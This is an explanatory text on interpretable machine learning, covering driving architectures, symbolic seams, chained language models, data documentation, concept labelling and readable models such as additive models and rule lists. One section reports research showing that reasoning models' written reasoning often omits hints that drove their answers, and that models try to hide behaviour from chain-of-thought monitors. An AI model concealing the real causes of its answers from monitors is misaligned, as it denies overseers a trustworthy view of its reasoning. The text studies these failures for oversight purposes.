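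An end-to-end system turns sensor data into driving commands, and its developers train the whole system on how well it drives. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) argues that this lets the system develop whatever internal representation best suits the full task, instead of one that suits a subtask such as drawing boxes around objects. It reports that by 2024–25 such systems had begun to surpass modular ones in driving performance and passenger comfort. Tesla adopted the approach in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network.

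Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved only part of the way from specialised modules to a single end-to-end model. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's early collections of modules as "modular spaghetti" that became unmaintainable at scale, and recommends fewer, larger models. But it rejects pure end-to-end systems because people can't easily tell how they reach decisions. A separate component in Waymo's cars checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting otherwise. Axios points out that the standards Waymo advocates also favour Waymo, given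 its long head start.

The public evidence doesn't settle which architecture is safer. *ML at Waymo*, a conference presentation (Tsui, 2026), reported that Waymo's service had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories of severity, over more than 170 million miles. Those figures are for the whole service, which also relies on lidar, radar and detailed maps, so they don't isolate the effect of dividing the software. The reports of Tesla's progress don't isolate it either, because Tesla changed its training data and its architecture together.

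The two sides are also more alike than their slogans suggest, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that turns camera data directly into a planned path, a list of objects and a map of the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar mixture in the company's main model. Its parts exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning arises in training, and Waymo can train them all together. The model also produces explicit objects and road features, which Waymo uses to check the car's plans, run simulations and evaluate its driving.

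That second set of outputs is readable, but it may not explain the plan. If the planner also uses the embeddings, a car could brake because of something that isn't in the list of objects. The embeddings are then a residual channel, like the opaque fourth term in the bank's score. To find out how much the list matters, engineers would have to delete an object from it, leave the embeddings unchanged and see whether the path changes. The validation component can do its job without this test, because a path through a parked car is unsafe regardless of how the planner chose it.

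### Symbolic seams

Schuler and colleagues propose a way of joining neural components that keeps the boundary readable. They call the joint a symbolic seam. It is a checkpoint in the connection between two components, and it has four parts: the type of object that may enter, the type that may leave, a numbered version of the rules in force, and a format for recording what happened. In their notation, a seam φ is a function

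φ : T_in × C^(v) → T_out × Status × Trace

where T_in and T_out are the permitted types, C^(v) is version v of the rules, Status records the outcome of the check, and Trace holds the version number and the evidence.

One example is an office assistant that answers questions and starts workflows under changing company policies. To order equipment, the language model would have to produce an object with fixed fields for the item, price and requester, instead of a sentence asking for a laptop. At the seam between the model and the workflow, software would check the object against version 12 of the purchasing rules, which might require a manager's approval above €5,000. When the company lowers the limit to €2,000, it issues version 13, reruns the check on logged orders and compares the results. It doesn't have to retrain the model or search through its prompts. An employee whose order was held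 up can see which rule applied.

Schuler and colleagues also require that people be able to change the rules without retraining the whole system, and that a change behind one seam have limited, traceable effects elsewhere. They present these as architectural standards and leave the practical tools to future work, so the proposal doesn't yet have results like those for the eye-scan and building systems. They say a seam makes the declared interface checkable but does not guarantee a complete account of the reasoning beyond it. The record would show that an order for a €3,000 laptop broke the €2,000 rule, but not why the language model chose that laptop.

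*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) instead proposes connecting specialist networks for sight, sound and language through a shared space of learned numbers. A scene then doesn't have to be reduced to fixed fields, and Luthra argues that people could still inspect each specialist's output. But the numbers in the shared space, like the bank's anonymous composites, have no stated meaning.

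### Language models that pass text

Many current systems chain language models together, with each model taking the previous one's text as input. Anyone can read that text, but Schuler and colleagues observe that common frameworks for building such chains usually leave the rules about what may pass between steps scattered through prompts and improvised checks.

Testing how a message affects the next component doesn't show how the message was produced. Suppose one model summarises a loan application and a second recommends a decision using only the summary. The summary includes the phrase "unstable employment", and the second model recommends refusal. The bank can delete the phrase and run the second model again to test whether it affected the recommendation. But the first model may have produced the phrase because the applicant had three jobs in two years, or because of the applicant's surname.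 To find out, the bank has to change the application and see whether the summary changes.

Much of the evidence on this comes from models that write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before answering. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and largely ignored it in others. Unlike the second model at the bank, these models can still see the original question, so their answers need not depend on the written reasoning.

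Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint to choose its answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages don't describe the models of late 2026, but they show that fluent, relevant reasoning can leave out a cause of the answer.

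A model's written reasoning is better evidence about a long calculation, which the model can't do without writing, than about a quick judgement, which it can justify afterwards. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated earlier experiments with harder versions of the behaviour that models had concealed. When a model needed the written steps to succeed, its text revealed what it was doing.

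Developers can exploit this by choosing what each model receives. If the bank's second model has access to the original application, it may not rely on the summary. If it receives only the summary, all its information about the applicant comes from text that people can read, although the first model may have left out a relevant detail. The bank can also require the first model to quote the line of the application that supports each claim, and use an ordinary program to confirm that the line exists. A genuine quotation doesn't prove that the model relied on it, but it gives the applicant something specific to dispute.

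### How the boundaries fail

Training components together can change what the labels passed between them mean. In the eye-scan system, the first network learned from outlines drawn by people, so "fluid" on its map meant fluid. If developers then trained both networks together and rewarded only correct referrals, the first might start marking other points as fluid because doing so improved the second network's referrals, and the map could become misleading.

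Suppose the bank's developers train a network that estimates the number of late payments jointly with the component that computes the score. The network might report 2.3 for an applicant who has made exactly two late payments, because people from that applicant's postcode repay less often. The extra 0.3 lowers the score by 0.24, and the letter attributes this to late payments. This is leakage, and it also occurs in concept bottlenecks, which place an interface of named concepts inside a single model. Developers can reduce it by continuing to penalise wrong counts during joint training, or by training the components separately. In either case, they should compare the interface values with independently checked records after every update. A rule in the specification that counts must be whole numbers would also help, because it would reject 2.3, but it would accept an incorrect count of 3.

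Errors also accumulate along a chain. If five components are each right 98 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and any one error makes the result wrong, the system is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵). With twenty components, the figure is about 67 per cent. Real errors are seldom independent, though. If all five components fail on the same blurred documents, the system could still be right nearly 98 per cent of the time. Some errors also don't affect the result. A slightly misplaced boundary on a tissue map, for example, may not change the referral. The two-stage eye system did no worse than the end-to-end network, so adding a component doesn't necessarily make the final result less accurate.

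Checks at the interfaces can recover some of the loss. If they caught half of each component's errors and sent those cases to a clerk who always corrected them, the five-component system would be right about 95 per cent of the time. An engineer can find the source of an error that gets through by working along the log, replacing each component's output with the correct value and rerunning everything after it. The result may be misleading if the components are learned. For example, a diagnostic network trained on maps that show too little fluid may have learned to compensate, so a correct map could make its diagnosis worse.

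## Preparing data, features and concept labels

Before training a model, developers need to check that their data supports the definitions shown in the interface. For example, an interface may define a late payment as one made more than 30 days after the due date, while the credit agency records only whether a payment was late. Bahador Khaleghi's series *The How of Explainable AI* (2019), published on the website Towards Data Science, divided this pre-modelling work into four activities: exploring the data, documenting it, summarising it with representative examples, and building features that people understand. Khaleghi noted that most researchers concentrated on explaining models after training. Developers who build a model around named concepts also need to obtain concept labels, which can be the largest job in preparing the data.

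### Exploring and documenting the data

*Harnessing value from data science in business* (Chomiak and Miktus, 2021) describes a company that wants to model how sales of canned drinks respond to price. A plot of can volumes shows a few very low numbers, which suggests that those rows are in litres and the rest in millilitres. An analyst can easily correct this error because cans come in a few standard sizes, but correcting errors in most data requires someone who knows the field. A similar plot would have revealed the bank's switch from years to months, because the typical account age would have jumped from 8 to 96.

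Data exploration describes a dataset and explains the model only indirectly. Benchekroun and colleagues point out that it can still help explain some of a model's behaviour, such as poor results on a class with few training examples.

Other problems don't show up in a plot. Chomiak and Miktus describe a health-care system in the United States that used spending on patients as a stand-in for their health. Black and White patients had unequal access to care, so equal spending did not mean equal need. Better input data raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Even if the spending figures were all accurate, the developers needed a written account of what they measured and what they left out.

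Several templates exist for such accounts, including datasheets for datasets, data statements and dataset nutrition labels. *Pre-modeling Explainability*, a set of lecture slides by Pastor, lists the points to address: why the dataset exists and who paid for it, what it contains, how people collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and how its owners distribute it and will maintain it. *Task 2*, guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, also suggests naming who is responsible at each stage and recording any data that developers filled in, added or removed. If the bank dropped every applicant with no account age, for example, an auditor needs to know that the model never learned from people without a credit history.

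### Choosing typical and untypical examples

A dataset of 100,000 applicants is too large to read, so analysts often pick a few typical cases, called prototypes. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes alone are misleading, and that people also need "criticisms", which are cases the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, finds both using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that measures how far apart two distributions are.

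The method starts from a kernel k(a, b), a function that gives the similarity of two cases. If x and x′ range over the whole dataset and s and s′ over the prototypes, then

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2 × mean k(x, s) + mean k(s, s′)

The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble the data, and the last penalises prototypes that resemble one another. A greedy algorithm adds whichever case lowers MMD² the most, then repeats the search until it reaches a limit set by the analyst. To find criticisms, it uses the witness function, which Gao (2017), in slides on the method, gives as the difference between a case's average similarity to one distribution and its average similarity to the other:

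f(x) = mean similarity of x to the data − mean similarity of x to the prototypes

A large positive value marks a region that the prototypes under-represent, and a large negative value marks one that they over-represent.

Suppose the bank has four applicants with average account ages of 2, 3, 4 and 9 years, and the similarity is 1 for equal ages, 0.5 for ages one year apart and 0 for ages two or more years apart. The mean similarity over all sixteen ordered pairs, including each applicant paired with themselves, is 0.375.

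| Account age | Mean similarity to the data | MMD² if this is the only prototype | Witness value if the prototype is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

The applicant with three-year-old accounts gives the lowest MMD² and becomes the prototype. Of the others, the nine-year case has the witness value furthest from zero, so it becomes the criticism. If the analyst had allowed two prototypes, the algorithm would have chosen the nine-year case as the second, which reduces MMD² to 0.125. Whether an applicant counts as typical or exceptional therefore depends partly on how many prototypes the analyst allows. It also depends on the kernel, because a similarity based on income would group the applicants differently. On real data, MMD-critic adds a term that favours variety, so that the criticisms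 don't all resemble one unusual case, as DEEL's *MMDCritic* documentation describes.

In a small pilot study by Kim and colleagues, participants performed best when they had both prototypes and criticisms, according to a reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper. That supports showing a loan officer some unusual cases alongside typical ones, though a pilot can't establish how much the unusual cases help.

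### Keeping features readable

Developers can also make data harder to understand when they turn it into model inputs. Standardisation, a common step, subtracts a variable's average and divides the result by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (2024) warns that such steps can leave features without units or clinical meaning.

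The loan formula shows the effect. Suppose applicants average a debt ratio of 0.3, half a late payment and accounts eight years old, with standard deviations of 0.2, 1 and 4. The same model then becomes:

score = 0.5 − 0.6 × (standardised debt ratio) − 0.8 × (standardised late payments) + 0.4 × (standardised account age)

The refused applicant's inputs are now 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5, and the score is still −1.2. But no clerk can explain an account age of −0.5. The late payments also appear to lower the score by 1.2 points instead of 1.6, because the formula now compares the applicant with the average applicant rather than with someone who has never paid late. Both figures are correct, but the bank has to state the comparison in any letter that quotes either one. The bank can reverse the standardization if it has kept the averages and standard deviations.

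Compression is harder to undo. Principal component analysis, a standard method, replaces many variables with a few weighted blends of them. The bank might keep a single blend:

blend = 0.6 × (standardised debt ratio) + 0.7 × (standardised late payments) − 0.4 × (standardised account age)

The model is now score = 0.5 − 1.1 × blend, and the applicant's blend of 1.55 again gives a score of about −1.2. It has one input instead of three, but the blend is as unhelpful to an applicant as the data supplier's anonymous composites. Engineers can multiply out the weights to recover the effect of each original variable, but fifty variables give fifty small effects, and a non-linear method may have no fixed weights to recover. Chomiak and Miktus mention a partial remedy called rotation, which recombines the blends so that each depends mainly on a few variables.

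Developers can instead build features with a plain meaning from the start. Pastor suggests sorting ages into bands, or replacing a long series of measurements with its average over each period. For the canned drinks, Chomiak and Miktus propose the ratio of competing brands' average prices, which a sales manager would recognise. However, a model given only the age bands "under 30" and "30 to 60" cannot distinguish people aged 31 and 59, although it separates people aged 29 and 30.

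Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, measured how choosing understandable features affects accuracy. They asked people to rate the features of two public datasets, one for predicting which customers will leave a phone company and the other for predicting who smokes from medical measurements. For each dataset, they took the ten most predictive features and kept the five that people had rated easiest to understand. They compared models trained on those five with models trained on the five most predictive. With the easier features, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) on the phone data fell by 1.5 percentage points for a decision tree and rose by 0.2 for a random forest, which combines many trees. On the smoking data, it fell by 0.5 points for the decision tree and 0.2 for the random forest. The features' average difficulty rating,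 on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by 0.30 to 0.36.

The loss of accuracy was therefore small, but the benefit is less certain. Rossberg and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the resulting explanations better. They kept the answers of 54 of the 163 people who began the survey, and these 54 were not necessarily the intended users of such explanations. Surprisingly, the feature people found hardest to understand in the medical data was hearing in the left ear, probably because the survey did not explain the measurement scale. Better documentation might have helped as much as choosing another feature.

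Data preparation also spoiled some of the explanations. Before training, Rossberg and colleagues split the contract type into separate yes-or-no columns, a common step called one-hot encoding. An explanation could then describe a customer's contract as "not Month-to-month" instead of naming its type. Another explanation gives a customer's tenure as 6487.79. The dataset records tenure in months, so this would be about 540 years. The most likely cause is a mistake in converting a standardised value back to months.

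### Where concept labels come from

The loan model can use columns that already have names. A model that takes images or text as input has no such columns, so developers who want it to compute with concepts need examples labelled with those concepts. Experts can supply these labels, as people did when they outlined tissues for the eye-scan system. Such labels can have a precise meaning, but they take so much work to produce that developers can cover only a short list of concepts.

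A language model can write the list of concepts much faster. Madsen and colleagues cite one project that used ChatGPT to define concepts for tasks such as sorting news and reviews, and another that had GPT-4 write sentences illustrating each of 40,000 frequent words from a collection of American English. They judged the first project's concepts too narrow for training a general language model, and found that the second project's single words could not express ideas that take several sentences to develop. A list written from a model's general knowledge may also omit concepts specific to the developers' own data.

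Madsen and colleagues therefore extracted concepts from the text itself. Their system, Atlas, works in three stages.

They sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics and computer code, and split them into 44 million chunks. Most chunks are about 150 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), because a label for a whole document tends to miss the separate ideas inside it. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, then gave each chunk about 10 to 15 short tags for its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. They chose this model partly because it was reliable, since formatting errors in even 1 per cent of chunks would have spoiled nearly half a million annotations. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

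**From tags to concepts.** Another model turned each distinct tag into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings lay close together, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 80,000 groups. Mistral Small scored samples from the centre, the edge and the whole of each group for coherence, and about 17,000 groups failed. For each remaining group, Mistral Small used 50 to 100 tags to write a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description. Software then merged near-duplicates over several rounds. The final vocabulary has 33,732 labels, of which about 33,600 came from these groups. The rest came from fixed lists covering tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to AI alignment.

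Madsen and colleagues trained a much smaller model on 2.3 million chunks to predict the concept labels, then ran it on about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens. The training examples listed the concepts each chunk had been tagged with but did not mark any concept as absent, so the training method had to treat a missing label as unknown rather than as a "no".

Meaning can shift as tags become concepts. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account of the system, includes a passage about a farmer and a god who compete for the goddess Inanna. The system tagged it "goddess-suitors", and this tag became the concept "Divine Feminine Figures", although both suitors are male.

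Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well labels fitted their chunks, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the concepts and 2.94 for the trained annotator's predictions on new chunks. They counted a score of 2 as a success, though the judge's instructions defined 2 as a minimal connection or a surface-level mention. The judge, Mistral Small, had also written the tags and named the concepts. People who rated small matched samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher, which is some reassurance that the judge was not too lenient.

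### Why a fluent label is not enough

A language model will supply a plausible name for almost any list of words. If a cluster mixes tags about pet pythons with tags about the Python programming language, the model might name it "Python basics" and a second model might approve the name, even though the cluster contains no single idea. Madsen and colleagues accept that an automatic judge can't rule this out, so they ran a two-phase study with people.

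They first collected evidence for each concept that did not depend on its name. For every word w and concept c, they calculated

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

which is how much more common the word is in chunks with that label than in all chunks. If "orbit" made up 2 per cent of the words in chunks about orbital mechanics and 0.01 per cent of words overall, its lift would be 200. In the first phase, nine people saw only the high-lift words for 100 concepts. They wrote a name for each list and rated how clearly it formed one recognisable concept. Of 303 responses, 55 per cent judged the concept recognisable, 27 per cent called it borderline and 17 per cent found the words incoherent or noisy.

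In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the same words, without knowing where each name came from. They gave 1,025 ratings across 34 concepts.

| Candidate name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas label | 3.98 |
| Name written by a person in the first phase | 3.50 |
| Label of another concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Label of a neighbouring concept in the subject hierarchy | 2.08 |
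| Deliberately generic filler (8 ratings only) | 1.62 |

The raters clearly preferred the Atlas labels to the wrong ones, which is good evidence that the naming step usually works. It's weaker evidence that the model names concepts better than people do, because Mistral Small had up to 100 tags per cluster to work from, while the people had only a word list. Atlas labels also outscored human names by 0.22 points on concepts whose words had seemed least coherent in the first phase. Madsen and colleagues stress that the advantage was larger, about 0.5 points, where the words were clearer, as we would expect if the model is naming something real. But we would also expect the smaller advantage if raters gave some credit for fluency. The 34 concepts are about 0.1 per cent of the library, and Madsen and colleagues say that particular uses may still need audits of individual concepts.

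### Missing concepts, disagreement and outdated records

Clustering can merge redundant tags, but it can't recover an idea that nobody tagged. The Atlas library also reflects the text it came from, with 38 per cent of its concepts in science and 8 per cent in medicine. Despite its size, it has gaps. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the language model trained on Atlas labels learned to distinguish British spelling, typing errors and broken characters, none of which it had been explicitly trained to recognise. A model has to represent such information outside its named concepts or lose it. Developers with a specific use in mind should ask experts which concepts are essential and check the library for each one, because a library's size doesn't show whether it contains them.

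Annotators may also disagree about what they are labelling. In the first phase of the Atlas study, annotators agreed unanimously on whether a concept's words were coherent for only 53 per cent of concepts. Differences between concepts accounted for less than half of the variation in ratings (intraclass correlation 0.43), and the rest came from differences among annotators and noise. Some disagreement was unavoidable with short word lists from technical fields. Developers can reduce such disagreement by defining each label with borderline examples, having several people label the same sample, and rewriting the definitions that cause it before anyone labels the rest.

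Broad labels cause a related problem. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes a second library, which Guide Labs built from educational web pages with a revised version of the system. The label "matter-of-fact" applies to 83.58 per cent of its chunks and "Informational" to 79.82 per cent. Almost 95 per cent of the "Informational" chunks are also labelled "matter-of-fact". Readers learn very little from an explanation that cites either label, and a model would have few examples for learning to distinguish the two.

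Documentation goes out of date as data and methods change, which is why Pastor's list includes maintenance. The two accounts of Atlas already differ. Monson and colleagues give one similarity threshold for merging concepts, 0.85, and describe stopping at 35,000, whereas Madsen and colleagues give three thresholds, starting at 0.95, and a final library of under 34,000. An engineer who followed the earlier account would probably build a different library. The second library has only 16,790 concepts, so a concept number must be accompanied by the library version to have a fixed meaning. The bank has the same problem if its credit agency changes the definition of a late payment from 30 days to 15. The column keeps its name and format, but its counts no longer mean what they did when the model was trained. The bank should store a version number with the data, the trained model and each logged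 decision, and recheck the documentation whenever a supplier announces a change.

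## Choosing a model whose parts can be read directly

Once the bank trusts the meaning of its columns, its developers can choose a model. The weighted sum in the loan example is easy to read, but it lowers the score by 0.8 for each late payment, whether it is the first or the fifth, and real borrowers' risk may not change by the same amount each time. Several families of models don't require such constant effects and still have parts that a person can read.

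### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here f₀ is a constant, and each fᵢ is a learned curve for one feature. The curve can bend, jump or flatten, but it depends only on that feature, so a person can plot it and see the feature's whole contribution. Developers can add terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of features and plot them as heat maps. For a yes-or-no outcome, the logistic function turns the total into a probability, as it does for the loan score.

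Statisticians have used such models since the 1980s, usually with smooth curves. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released a version called the explainable boosting machine (EBM) in *InterpretML* (2019), which builds its curves from decision trees. Training starts with the constant alone. The program fits a very small tree that uses only the debt ratio to the remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the debt-ratio curve. It then does the same for late payments and account age, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. Each step is so small that the order of the features hardly matters. Ordinary boosted trees, such as XGBoost's, also correct errors step by step, but they mix features within a tree. In an EBM, the thousands of trees for one feature add up to a function of that feature alone, which the program can store as a lookup table.

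The program then ranks every possible pair by how much of the remaining error it could remove, and keeps the best few. It also repeats the training on random resamples of the data, averages the results, and uses the spread between repetitions to put error bars on each curve.

Suppose the bank trains an EBM, and its table for late payments gives +0.4 for none, −0.5 for one, −1.3 for two and −1.5 for three or more. The refused applicant's score would be a sum of looked-up values:

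| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | +0.5 |
| Debt ratio | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Late payments | 2 | −1.3 |
| Account age | 6 years | −0.1 |
| Debt ratio with late payments | 0.4 and 2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | −1.3 |

The logistic function converts the score of −1.3 to a repayment probability of about 21 per cent. The late-payment term, also −1.3, is measured relative to the average applicant, as with standardised inputs, because each curve averages zero over the training data. If the applicant had never paid late, that term would rise by 1.7. The pair term would also change, say from −0.2 to 0. Together, these changes would raise the score to 0.6, or a probability of about 65 per cent.

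### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for readable curves comes from a mid-1990s medical project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

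The team nevertheless rejected the neural networks for use on patients. Another of its methods, which learned readable rules, had found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would put asthmatics in danger. The neural networks had surely learned it too, and the researchers knew several ways to correct them, such as removing the asthma column. But they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. They chose logistic regression, in which they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

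Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairs, the method that EBMs implement, on 9,847 patients from the same project. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs of features. On 4,352 other patients, its AUC was 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on this dataset. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

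Their plots also exposed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, possibly because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The hospitals had entered normal or unmeasured rates as 0, which covered 91 per cent of patients. The predicted risk also fell after the age of 100, where there was little data. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) fixed this by preventing the curve from falling as age increases. The bank could likewise require that an extra late payment never raise the score.

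A readable term is easy to repair, but it doesn't supply the right value. The dataset contains almost no asthmatics whom hospitals treated as ordinary patients, so doctors have to supply the correct risk for them. Test data from the same hospitals can't confirm the repair and would probably make the repaired model look slightly worse, because asthmatics there did survive more often.

### Rule lists and point scores

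An additive model with 56 curves is decomposable in Lipton's sense, but nobody can work out its predictions in their head. Rule lists and point scores are small enough for people to do so.

A rule list is a chain of "if … else if … else" statements. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), describes an algorithm called CORELS, which finds the list that minimises

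error rate + λ × (number of rules)

The developer sets λ, the penalty for each rule in the list. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it improves accuracy on the training data by more than one percentage point. It builds lists one rule at a time and abandons a partial list once it can prove that no continuation would beat the best list so far. When it finishes, the developer knows that no better list can be built from the rules it was given. An ordinary decision-tree program can't guarantee the best tree, because it picks the question that looks best at each step and never revisits that choice.

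Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* gives a list of rules, learned by the CORELS algorithm, for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses a questionnaire of more than a hundred items. Anyone can see that the list treats young men and young women differently, and object to it, but being readable doesn't make the list fair.

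Algorithms that search for provably optimal sparse trees can also make decision trees smaller. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares one such algorithm, GOSDT, with ordinary decision trees. GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes and predicted only slightly worse. However, GOSDT takes longer to train, and it was sensitive to data in which one outcome is rare, as loan default often is.

A point score is a weighted sum with small whole-number weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classes it as a special case of a linear model, which is itself a special case of an additive model. Doctors use one called 2HELPS2B to estimate the risk of seizures in hospital patients from brain recordings. A patient gets two points for one pattern of brain activity and one point for each of five other findings, including an earlier seizure. The risk is the logistic function of (points − 3), so 0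 points means about 5 per cent, 3 points means 50 per cent and 5 points means 88 per cent. A doctor can calculate the risk at the bedside and see at once which findings added to it.

Developers can't reliably get a good whole-number score by rounding an ordinary model's weights. Rounding the loan formula's weights of −3.0, −0.8 and 0.1 gives −3, −1 and 0, which removes account age even though ten more years of history were worth a full point. Methods such as RiskSLIM, by Ustun and Rudin, search among whole-number weights directly, and could use an input like "accounts older than ten years" in place of age in years.

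### Prototype networks for images

None of these models works well on raw images, because a single pixel has no stable meaning. Prototype networks try to explain an image by comparison, as a birdwatcher might say a bird's head looks like a cardinal's. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2019) and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species.

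An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid, for example seven cells by seven, with a list of numbers for each cell. ProtoPNet also stores about ten prototypes per species, each of them a list of the same length. During training, the program replaces every prototype with the closest cell from a training photograph of its own species, so that people can look at the image part it came from. To classify a new bird, the network finds the cell nearest to each prototype and computes

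similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the cardinal has three prototypes, for the head, wing and tail, and their squared distances from the nearest cells are 0.1, 1 and 4. With ε at 0.0001, the similarities are about 2.4, 0.7 and 0.2. If each has a weight of 1, the cardinal's score is 3.3, and the network chooses the species with the highest score. Accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same networks without prototypes.

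The step from similarities to a class score is as easy to follow as the bank's formula, and it passes the path test. The similarities themselves are harder to interpret, because the network compares lists of numbers that nobody has labelled, and each cell's numbers can depend on much more of the photograph than the patch the viewer sees.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). After they altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, a prototype of a bird's head matched a bird's belly. They also trained a network on photographs with only some classes JPEG-compressed. Compression then changed the similarity scores of images that looked the same to people, though a viewer would have assumed the match was about feathers or a beak. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues also found that people often judged similarity differently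 from the network.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues offer a partial remedy in *This Looks Like That, Because...* (2021). They change an image's colour, texture, shape or contrast and record which change lowers its similarity to a prototype. They can then label a match as depending mainly on colour, for example. The label comes from analysis after training, so an explanation that was meant to be built into the model still depends on post-hoc work. Concept bottlenecks avoid this problem by training the network to predict concepts that people have named.

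### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's paper is the standard argument for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. Rudin first points out that if a separate explanation always agreed with the black box, it would be an equivalent model, and the bank could use it and discard the original. If the explanation agrees only 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and neither the clerk nor the applicant knows which one.

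Rudin also gives practical reasons to prefer readable models. Staff often type in data by hand, and a mistake in one of a hundred inputs is hard to notice when nobody can see how the inputs combine. Companies that sell secret models profit from them without bearing the full consequences of the models' errors. Developers who can read a model also find faults in the data, as Caruana and colleagues did with heart rate. After several rounds of such work, the readable model may be more accurate than the black box would have been.

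All of this would matter less if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin denies that they usually are, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and supports this with what researchers call the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is a model's average error and f* is the best model in some large class, the set contains every model f for which

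L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a small loss that the developer can accept. Data on human affairs is noisy and limited, so a great many models usually fit about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

This argument is about likelihood, so it doesn't prove that a given dataset has an accurate readable model. Even when one exists, finding it can be a hard computational problem. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that very different algorithms tended to perform alike on datasets with large Rashomon sets. So if a bank's boosted trees, neural network and logistic regression all have nearly the same error, its developers have good reason to look for a simpler model.

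Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker proposal seems hard to oppose, because it requires only a measurement that a careful developer would make anyway.

The logical point is weaker than it looks, because an explanation can be useful without imitating the whole model. "We would have approved the loan with no late payments" answers one question, and the bank can check it exactly by rerunning the system, however complex the model is. The set of equally accurate models also creates a difficulty for Rudin's side. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that models in this set can explain the same data in very different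 ways. A bank that picks a readable one knows exactly how it computes its scores, but can't conclude that borrowers behave as the model's curves suggest.

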